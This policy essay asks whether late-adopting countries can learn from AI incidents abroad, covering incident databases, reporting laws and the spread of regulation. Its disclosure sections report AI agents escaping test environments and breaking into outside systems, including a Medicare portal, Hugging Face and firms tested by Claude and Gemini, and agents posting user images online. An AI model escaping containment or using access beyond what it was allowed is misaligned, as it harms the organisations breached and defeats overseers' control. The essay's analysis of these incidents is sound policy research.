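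Hospitals and ministries adopt AI more slowly. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* finds that countries differ sharply in their ability to turn access into better public services, because some lack electricity, data, skilled staff or working institutions. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and were using AI in public services years before ChatGPT. The lags between countries are probably years long here, but nobody can say how many years. There seems to be no series like Microsoft's that dates the arrival of AI in each country's hospitals or government offices.

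Even in the United States, most AI use is still light. Generative AI accounted for 6.3% of working hours in May 2026, according to Nordqvist, although nearly half of workers used it. A clerk who does the other 94% unaided can still catch many of the AI's mistakes. A country at that stage can watch what happens where companies hand over more of the work.

### Two windows

The learning window, W = L − (D + T + R), is the lag minus the time taken by detection, reporting and response. It differs greatly between chatbots and driverless taxis.

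In the chatbot case, the harm surfaced slowly. In August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the parents of a Californian teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. L was zero in every country that had ChatGPT from the start, so W was negative however quickly the news spread. A Belgian newspaper had reported as early as March 2023 that a man had died after weeks of talking to another company's chatbot. Treating that report as detection would cut D to four months, but there would still be no window.

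The usage lag gives the South some protection, because fewer people there had used chatbots heavily by the time of the warning. But it is too short to replace L in the formula. Even 29 months would be four months shorter than the time the harm took to surface.

Driverless taxis need vehicles, detailed maps and permission from a local authority, so they have spread far more slowly. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo's rival Cruise. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit that month, and the company recalled its software.

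China's first paid rides without anyone at the wheel began in August 2022, in Wuhan and Chongqing. Abu Dhabi's began in November 2025. The table gives W in months for the dragging accident and the chatbot harm, assuming that the news took a month to arrive and that officials needed a year to act on it. Both assumptions may be optimistic, since reports of AI incidents can take much longer to reach another country.

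| Harm and place | L | D | T | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safeguards failing in long conversations, any country with ChatGPT from the start | 0 | 33 | 1 | 12 | −46 |
| Driverless taxi dragging a pedestrian, China | 22 | 36 | 1 | 12 | −27 |
| The same, Abu Dhabi | 61 | 36 | 1 | 12 | +12 |
| The same, a country with no driverless taxis by December 2026 | at least 74 | 36 | 1 | 12 | at least +25 |

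Abu Dhabi's officials had a year to spare, enough time to ask every operator what its cars do after hitting someone. We can't tell from the formula whether they did. China already had driverless taxis when the accident happened, so its regulators, like California's, could only respond afterwards.

Governments have far more control over L for taxis than for chatbots. A city can refuse a permit until an operator answers its questions, and a health ministry can decide when its hospitals may buy a diagnostic system. Neither can easily delay an app that people download to their phones. A government with few staff would therefore do better to focus on uses that need its permission, where it can still lengthen the window.

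### When the lesson is older than the model

A report about last year's version of a chatbot may not describe this year's, because the company can replace the model behind it several times a year and keep the same name. By contrast, the thalidomide that Merrell wanted to sell in 1960 was the same molecule that had injured people in West Germany.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. The horizon has actually grown a little more slowly, from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on new and harder tasks, in November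 2026. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so the figures are weaker evidence about other uses, such as medical advice.

At the pace of progress METR measures, an open-weight model four to eight months behind the frontier has a time horizon two to five times shorter. For a country that adopts two years late, the gap between the models covered by the evidence and the models it is adopting is far wider. Incident reports from 2024 contain very little about agents that work unsupervised for a day, because hardly any existed. Reports about how people respond to a chatbot should stay useful for longer, since a lonely teenager, for example, may confide in this year's model for the same reasons as in last year's.

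Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives this fading a mathematical form in a model of a single AI laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Safety knowledge, S, grows with research and shrinks as the models improve:

dS/dt = new knowledge per month − d × (dF/dt) × S

F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the transfer loss, which sets how fast old knowledge loses its value as F rises. If nobody learns anything new while F rises by ΔF, the share of the old knowledge that survives is e^(−d × ΔF). With d equal to ln 2 (about 0.69), half survives a rise from 0 to 1.

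The effect on safety is larger than that suggests, because the risk is multiplied by e^(−S). Suppose a government's lessons cut the risk from today's models to one-eighth of what it would be without them, so S is ln 8, or 2.08. After F rises by half a unit, 71% of the knowledge survives, S falls to 1.47, and the risk is 23% of what it would be without the lessons. After a full unit, half of the knowledge survives, S is 1.04, and the risk is 35% of what it would be without the lessons, or nearly three times what it would be if they had kept their full value.

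How many months it takes for old lessons to go stale depends on the pace of progress. Gan's scale runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the scenario covers this scale in 18 months, with about 15 for the first half and three for the second. Old lessons therefore become as stale in the last three months as in the 15 before them. Since the whole scale covers a future period, one unit can't be converted into a number of METR's doublings.

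A pause is also less useful if lessons fade. In the scenario, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75% without a pause. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts that risk by 60 percentage points if lessons last, but by only 44 if half of the knowledge fades. Starting the pause later barely helps unless stronger models make safety research more productive. If its productivity triples over the period and half the knowledge still fades, the best time to pause is about nine months in, which cuts the risk by three points more than pausing at the start.

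These are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgment, nobody has measured d, and Gan's main scenario sets it to zero. The model also covers only one country. But the same term can apply to a latecomer that learns from incidents abroad and then adopts a newer AI system than the one involved. A longer lag gives the latecomer more time to act on a lesson but makes the lesson less relevant.

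A latecomer can avoid part of this trade-off by adopting an older model. If a health ministry allowed its hospitals to use only versions that had been on the market for a year, the incident evidence would apply to the product they were using. Open-weight models suit such a rule because a hospital can keep the same version for as long as it likes, while a company can retire a closed one. The hospitals would miss a year of progress, and older versions may be easier to trick into giving harmful answers. The rule also wouldn't bind patients, who could still ask the newest chatbot about their symptoms.

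## Does evidence about AI incidents reach other countries?

The learning windows for chatbots and driverless taxis are based on the assumption that news of a harm takes a month to reach other countries. Newspapers around the world report it when a driverless taxi drags a pedestrian, so that news may take less than a month. Most AI harms don't get that coverage. Before a foreign regulator can act on one, someone has to notice it, connect it to an AI system, record it and pass it on.

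### How incidents get lost

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes six filters that an AI incident must pass through to reach a public database: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and fit with its definition of an incident. An official must then read the report and act on it before it can protect anyone.

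Slow harms, and harms spread thinly over many people, tend to go undetected. Other harms are noticed but not attributed to AI, because a person who is refused a loan, for example, may never learn that software made the decision. Records disappear when a company replaces a system. Companies keep some incidents to themselves to avoid embarrassment, and governments suppress some that involve terrorism. An incident database can miss a report in a local newspaper that its contributors don't read. Its editors may also reject a case, since databases disagree about what counts as an incident, such as a scientific journal printing AI-written text.

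Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist reports the story, and the company eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

The losses at each of the six filters multiply. Suppose a fatal crash in California has a 90% chance of passing each filter, and the credit-scoring case has a 50% chance. The crash then has a 53% chance of entering a database, and the credit-scoring case less than 2%. These percentages are invented, but they show how differences at each step can produce a record made up almost entirely of dramatic accidents in rich countries.

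### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from news articles, listed 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Hazards are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

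A third collection, the AIAAIC repository, records where incidents happened. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that the United States, Britain and China accounted for about 60% of its 905 entries as of May 2024. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, had 2.3%. The AI Incident Database had no field for the country. Its most frequent sources were American and British outlets, led by *The Guardian*, and four named people had submitted about half of its incidents.

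The OECD's monitor collects far more because it is automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles about AI, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may record a lawsuit filed months after an accident as a new incident. Researchers still rely heavily on the monitor. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, and 1,143 of them came from the monitor.

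Raw counts can mislead a foreign official about whether a danger is growing. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots responded badly to people thinking of suicide or self-harm. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then used figures that OpenAI had published about its users to estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million American conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which people sought help related to self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in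 it. If it is even roughly right, the databases captured almost none of the harm, and an official who counted entries would have seen a tenfold rise while the harm was becoming less common per conversation.

The entries also arrive late. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three collections and found 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. For incidents with a known start of harm and a known date under which a database listed it, the median gap between the two was 117 days, and for a quarter of them it was 485 days or more. Some of these harms built up over months, so the gap includes the time taken to detect them as well as to report them.

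A regulator who reads an entry in the AI Incident Database may learn little about the cause of the incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note that the database's founders took aviation as their model, but most press articles lack the technical detail that would help another developer avoid the same failure. In 2023, the editors began recording official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have received one.

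In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, so that governments and databases could describe incidents in the same way. Agarwal and Nene had found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC shared only six data fields, so a common format was clearly needed. It makes reports from different countries easier to compare. But it can't capture cases that are never reported, such as that of the credit-scoring victims, and governments don't have to use it.

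### Who has to report, and to whom

Few laws require anyone to report an AI incident. The table follows Mengesha and colleagues' account, which describes the position in May 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
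| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | The state's emergency services office |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same | State authorities |

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. An official in Nairobi would therefore learn of a serious incident in Germany only if the German authorities chose to share the report or a journalist covered the incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

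Mengesha and colleagues add that no other jurisdiction requires or even encourages AI-specific reporting. The claim about encouragement is probably too strong, because the comparison of twenty middle powers found that Japan and Kenya have non-binding provisions on incident reporting. Rules for particular industries also cover some AI incidents, such as crashes of automated cars in the United States.

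Medicine and aviation have had international channels for decades. Since 1968, in a World Health Organization programme that followed the thalidomide disaster, national centres have sent reports of suspected drug reactions to a common database, now in Uppsala, Sweden. Doctors can report a reaction without proof that the drug caused it. A reaction seen twice in each of ten countries may stand out in the database even if no single country would have noticed it. The programme depends on local reporting, which is weak in much of Africa, so it has some of the same gaps as the AI databases.

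In aviation, the country where an airliner crashes has to notify the countries where it was designed, built and registered, and its investigators are expected to publish their findings. Richards and colleagues illustrate the value of such reports with the first case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, after which a researcher used the public investigation files to identify 24 separate sources of risk. Most entries in the AI Incident Database have no such file. However, a duty to report accidents doesn't cover everything a regulator knows. For example, the FAA did not share its estimate of future 737 MAX crashes.

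### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI's researchers asked an unreleased AI agent to look into spending on medicines. The agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI decided when and how to tell the Australians. Australia had no AI-specific reporting law, and California's law may not have required a report either, because the breach injured nobody.

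Documents that the government later tabled in parliament allow a day-by-day reconstruction, which appears in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing past runs of its agents |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
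| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the weakness and alerts the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | 97 | The prime minister announces it |

Detection time, D, was up to 54 days. T, the time the news then took to reach the Australian government, was at least 29 days, or 30 if T ends when somebody read the email. Some of that month may have been spent checking what the agent had done. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. In 1961, by contrast, Merrell telephoned the FDA within days of thalidomide's withdrawal in West Germany.

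T was longer for everyone else. A government that ran a similar portal could not have read about the breach until 24 September, at least 43 days after OpenAI recorded it. The one month assumed for chatbots and taxis is therefore about right for a government that a company contacts directly, but too short for one that has to wait for the news.

At a press conference in New York, Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the delay in notification and the way it was made were unacceptable, and that he had told OpenAI's chief executive so (*Press conference*, 2026). In its email, OpenAI reported no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Albanese also said that nobody's personal details appeared to be affected, though the investigation was continuing. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government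 systems might have been compromised.

Officials responded quickly once they had read the email. The agency was strengthening the portal's security by 14 September, four days after OpenAI sent it, and the government set up a taskforce ten days later. The wider response will take much longer, since the government plans to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027.

The breach also shows a gap in the idea of a learning window, because a country can be harmed by somebody else's AI agents no matter how long it delays using agents in its own hospitals. Australia had not adopted this agent, and nobody outside OpenAI could have. L was effectively zero because the agent reached the portal over the internet from wherever OpenAI was running it. W was about minus 87 days if only the first repairs count as the response.

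### The laboratories' disclosures

The Medicare breach was one of many incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), together with a technical report. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed several signs weeks earlier that its models were escaping from their test environments. If staff had acted on those signs, D would have been shorter and the Hugging Face breach might not have happened.

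On 16 September OpenAI described six other incidents and announced a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Nine days later it disclosed that its agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online, along with dozens of incidents involving third parties (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online*). On 16 October it disclosed four more cases. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By then the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

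Other companies had similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. Meta and Google also confirmed such cases, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

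These reports are much more detailed than most press articles, and any government can read them. But each company chose what to disclose and when. Outsiders can't tell whether a company with few published incidents has safer models or has searched its records less thoroughly. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare breach only by reviewing billions of past runs.

The European Commission acted on events that American companies had disclosed. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The questions came at most eleven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure on 30 July, and any formal investigation would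 open more than four months after it.

The published reports may not have been the Commission's only source, since companies may also have reported to the AI Office in confidence. The Commission is also in an unusual position because both companies sell in the EU and, since August, it has been able to fine them. A small state could read the same disclosures on the same day, but it would have little means of making a company answer its questions. Even the Commission may have less power than it appears to, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests in which these incidents happened. If they are right, the exemption could also weaken the duty to report such incidents.

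### Do companies learn from one another's incidents?

A company that operates in many countries can apply a lesson in all of them without any government's help, if it pays attention to its competitors' accidents. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for signs of this in American securities filings, in which listed companies must warn investors of important risks and can be liable for misleading statements.

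One study compared 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only about 1% of incidents led to a change in the filing that mentioned them.

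The test of learning covered the 972 occasions when a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year after the company's own incident of that type. Incidents at other companies preceded 98% of them, but this could be coincidence rather than learning, because incidents of most types are now so common that almost any date falls soon after one at another company.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies reacted together to ChatGPT rather than gradually learning from those that had disclosed AI risks first. The timing supports this. Tesla warned investors in 2016 that drivers might rely too heavily on its driver assistance, and Microsoft disclosed five types of AI risk in 2018, but few companies followed them. At the end of 2022, no type of risk appeared in the filings of more than 10% of the companies. Of the new disclosures, 94% came in 2023 or later, and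 27% came in the first three months of 2024 alone, when companies filed their first full round of annual reports after ChatGPT's release.

A warning to investors is only an indirect sign of what engineers have learned, since a company can fix its product after a competitor's accident without mentioning the fix in a filing. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was publicly listed during the study period.

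## Do AI safety rules spread along with the technology?

A rule can protect people outside the country that makes it. If the EU required AI companies to contain their agents better during tests, and OpenAI changed its practice to comply, Australians would be safer without an Australian law. The law professor Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) separates its *de jure* form, in which other governments copy an EU law, from its *de facto* form, in which companies follow it in every market. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, spread in both ways. Brazil's 2020 law drew on it, and companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide.

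The political scientist David Vogel described a related "California effect" in 1995. Carmakers had to meet California's strict exhaust limits to sell cars there. Once they had paid for cleaner cars, they had less reason to fight similar limits elsewhere, and could gain from limits that their rivals weren't ready to meet. Other American states then adopted California's limits.

A country that gets safer products through the *de facto* form is free riding on European regulation, but it costs Europeans nothing.

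### Which conditions AI meets

Bradford sets five conditions for the Brussels effect. The regulating market must be large, its authorities must be able to enforce the rules, and the rules must be stricter than elsewhere. The market must also be *inelastic*, meaning that companies can't escape the rules by taking their business somewhere else. Finally, the product must be *non-divisible*, meaning that a company can't cheaply make one version for the regulated market and another for everyone else.

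The EU market is large, and its rules for AI models are stricter than any in the United States. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, finds that the EU rules cover more models, risks and types of harm than any American state law. The market is also fairly inelastic, because the rules apply to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. Open-weight models are an exception, since people can keep using copies they already downloaded.

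Enforcement is weaker. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer report in *Global AI Governance* that at the end of 2024 the EU planned to give its AI Office €46.5 million, while Britain had earmarked €116 million for its testing institute. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

Whether AI is divisible depends on the rule. Suppose a company has 20 million users in the EU and 80 million elsewhere, and a separate European version would cost $5 million a year. If an EU rule leads it to test its model and fix a fault, it will give everyone the corrected model, because doing so costs nothing extra. If another rule requires human reviewers who cost $1 per user a year, extending them to the rest of the world would cost $80 million a year, so the company would rather pay the $5 million and provide reviewers only for Europeans.

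On this reasoning, safety work on the model itself should spread with the model, while work that a company repeats for each user or country should not. In Myanmar, Facebook had the same written rules as elsewhere but far fewer reviewers. Release decisions can also easily differ between groups of users. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

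### The EU's own rules

The AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against hackers. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only on 2 August 2026.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission can escalate a case by demanding documents, then examining the model itself, including its source code, and then ordering the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

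The European Commission says its first choice is technical talks with companies, and it holds its formal powers in reserve. Its October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins are an early test of this approach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked whether the agents had breached any organisation based in the EU, and that a formal investigation could slip to January. People familiar with the matter said the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. If the Commission wins that argument, other countries should benefit too, because a laboratory that contains its agents properly protects people everywhere.

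In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, delayed most of the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. These rules will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A government that wanted to see how the rules worked before copying them will have to wait at least 16 months longer.

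The same amendment tightened one rule by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In January the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images linked to its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform. The timing suggests that legislators were responding to a recent harm, and the ban applies within eleven months of the investigation's opening.

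### What other legislators kept

The table compares the EU's rules for the most powerful models with four other laws. The entries for the American states draw mainly on CSIS, and those for South Korea on the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters.

| Law | Testing before release | Incident reports | Power to withdraw a model | Penalties | Authority |
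|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer must evaluate the model; a code of practice adds outside testers, with exceptions | Within 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | AI Office, short of staff |
| South Korea, in force since January 2026 | Developer must assess and reduce risks | Developer must monitor incidents and submit its safety results | Ministry can order a company to stop a violation | Up to 30 million won (about $21,000), mostly deferred in 2026 | Science ministry |
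| California, SB 53 | Developer must assess risks; outside testing optional | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | Within 72 hours | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | New office in the state's financial regulator |
| Japan, 2025 promotion law | Voluntary | Voluntary | No | None | Cabinet body that can advise companies |

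South Korea's AI law adopts much of the EU's vocabulary but is much weaker. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials called the law's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. The EU's duties had applied since the previous August. The Korean duties cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. CSIS cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that found three models above the Korean threshold in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI, and about fifteen more above only the EU's. The count is probably too low, because companies seldom publish how much computing they use. But if it is even roughly right, the duties cost Korean companies nothing.

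The penalties are even weaker. A developer that skips its risk assessment faces a fine only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem, and the maximum fine is about the price of a small car. The ministry is also deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except where AI causes serious harm such as a death. Min, a privacy lawyer, calls the regulatory part of the law largely symbolic in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary on the draft rules.

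Min expects the country's older privacy law to do most of the actual regulating of AI. The privacy regulator has already acted: in February 2025, a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot, it announced a suspension of new downloads over possible breaches. The new AI law is likely to work much more slowly.

Korean legislators introduced nine bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 to amend the country's AI Basic Act, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and control models that threaten national security, and its sponsors argue that powerful new models have made such threats real. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Other bills would loosen the law, such as by exempting simple photo editing from the duty to label AI-generated images. None had passed by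 early August.

### How American states dropped the strictest provisions

California's legislature passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies that rent out computing power to check their customers. The state's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and mostly requires developers to publish how they manage severe risks.

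New York's bill also lost provisions before it became law. Early versions banned the release of models that posed too great a risk, required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final text does none of these. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly converged on SB 53 once California had settled on it. This is nearly the reverse of what happened with cars, because the Californian rule that spread was the mild one. Illinois is an exception, as its SB 315, approved in 2026, requires outside evaluation.

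Federal law may stop the states from going further. A bipartisan draft published in June 2026 uses the same basic provisions as the state laws and would block states from regulating AI development for three years.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and California gives them 15, but neither report would have gone to Australia.

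### Why so few countries copied the EU

CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, found in 2025 that the EU's AI Act had inspired few other countries. Peru had two AI laws that echoed it, but analysts doubted it had the means to enforce them. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house, after industry had weakened some provisions. CEPA also counted Canada as a possible follower, but the Canadian bill had lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued. Norway, which belongs to the EU's single market, is adopting the Act itself.

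Two Asian countries have since passed laws that sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does. Kazakhstan's took effect in January 2026 and Vietnam's in March. Neither has been in force for a year, so it is too early to judge how they work.

CEPA's explanation is that the Act is hard to understand, arrived before any international agreement and imposes costs on companies before they can sell anything. Many governments also expect more benefit than harm from AI. These are reasonable objections, but CEPA expected that a scandal could lead governments to use the Act as an "off-the-shelf" template. The break-ins of 2026 were that kind of scandal, and Australia has since promised legislation for 2027 while Korean politicians want tighter rules. Neither country has announced that it will follow the EU's text.

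Crum argues that experimentalist governance describes AI regulation better than the Brussels effect does. Political scientists use the term for cases where several governments face the same uncertain problem, try different rules, watch one another's results and copy what works. Crum's reasons are that AI's risks are less well understood than those of data protection, and that the Act mostly prescribes procedures whose content regulators will fill in later. The EU's amendment of the Act after two years fits this account, as do the differences between the laws in the table.

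The comparison with experiments fails where there are no results to observe. The EU's rules for high-risk uses do not apply yet, the Korean ministry is deferring fines, and the Commission is still asking questions in its first cases against AI developers. For now, governments can copy the wording of one another's rules but can't learn from their effects. They could begin to learn if the Commission published its findings.

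CSIS rejects the Brussels effect for another reason, arguing that American and European rules evolved together, as the same companies, academics and campaigners advised both sides. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported California's first bill and then chaired a group that drafted the EU's code. Most American bills use a computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 order. On this evidence, CSIS explains better than the Brussels effect why the frontier rules look alike. It also notes that nobody from the Global South took part in writing them. Most late adopters therefore have to choose among rules designed for the countries that build the models.

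AI safety rules also spread slowly because a country that copies a law requiring developers to reduce risk can't import a cheap and proven way of reducing it. Poorer countries limited sulphur dioxide from coal earlier in their development partly because they could buy a scrubber that worked. No company sells an equivalent for frontier AI. CSIS cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which warns that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards.

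### Would companies move to escape the rules?

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments face a trade-off. If each country writes its own rules, companies have to meet many sets of requirements and can exploit the gaps between them through regulatory arbitrage, arranging their business so that it falls under weaker rules. Common rules would close the gaps, but governments have different interests, and each wants rules that favour its own industry. Lancieri expects countries with similar interests to form clubs, but still expects the rivalry to pull them towards isolation.

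Moving out of the EU or South Korea would do little to free an AI company from their AI laws, because both laws apply to foreign companies that serve local users. To avoid them, a company would have to give up the market, which the large developers haven't done in Europe. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the EU's code of practice. Meta refused, but it remains subject to the EU's AI Act and can expect more questions from the European Commission.

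Companies have easier ways to avoid a rule than moving. A developer could keep its most dangerous work inside the laboratory, where the research exemption may apply. It could also stay under a computing threshold by training a smaller model that copies the abilities of a larger one. An early version of New York's bill covered such models because of DeepSeek's R1, but legislators removed the provision. The EU's AI Office can close this gap by designating a smaller model as dangerous.

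Governments' fear that firms will move to countries with looser rules may matter more than actual moves. South Korea renamed its National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which Min reads as a shift from oversight to growth. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI after pressure from companies and politicians. We can't tell how much of either change came from a fear that firms would leave, because South Korea and the EU also wanted to help their own companies grow.

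### What a state that only uses AI can do

Hacker and colleagues are more hopeful about countries that build no models of their own, which they call deployer states. They argue that these countries can regulate the local businesses that use AI. A bank that uses a foreign model to approve loans has an office, a licence and customers in the country, so the government can punish it without foreign help. Its competitors will complain if it ignores rules that they obey. Regulators may also find it easier to hire people who understand a loan system than people who can examine a frontier model.

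This argument is sound for hospitals, banks and taxi fleets. It's much weaker for chatbots, because there is no local business to regulate. It also depends on many firms competing to build applications. If the developers sell the applications themselves, a small state again has to deal with a very large company. The EU seems to have anticipated this, since the AI Office now supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model.

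Hacker and colleagues advise deployer states to work together on technical standards to influence developers. International standards bodies usually give each country one vote, so Kenya's counts as much as Germany's. A company that follows recognised standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act, which gives those standards legal weight. However, standards are slow to develop, and the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules partly because the standards weren't ready. Countries that can't send engineers to the meetings also gain little from having a vote.

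Large buyers also have some leverage. Several governments could jointly buy AI for their schools and hospitals and refuse any model whose developer won't share its test results. South Korea already gives preference in public purchasing to high-impact AI that has undergone an impact assessment. This rule costs the state little and requires no power over foreign companies.

### What are the waiting governments waiting for?

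Waiting helps a government only if the evidence could change its decision, as was possible for the country that waited in the two-country game.

Few governments have said what evidence would lead them to adopt stricter AI rules. CEPA's account of Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Japan describes lighter approaches but identifies no event or measurement that would lead to stricter ones. The British government has told Parliament only that legislation on testing could eventually follow. After Mythos, a US official said that models should go through a process and be released once "proven safe", but the order that followed in June created a voluntary scheme with no test that a model could fail.

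South Korea comes closest to having a stated trigger for changing its rules, since a death or human rights violation would end the grace period for the company involved. But that would only lead to enforcement of the existing law, and someone would have to be harmed first. The EU also set a condition when it proposed delaying its high-risk rules, which were to start once standards and inspection bodies were ready. That condition was unrelated to harm, and the final version replaced it with fixed dates.

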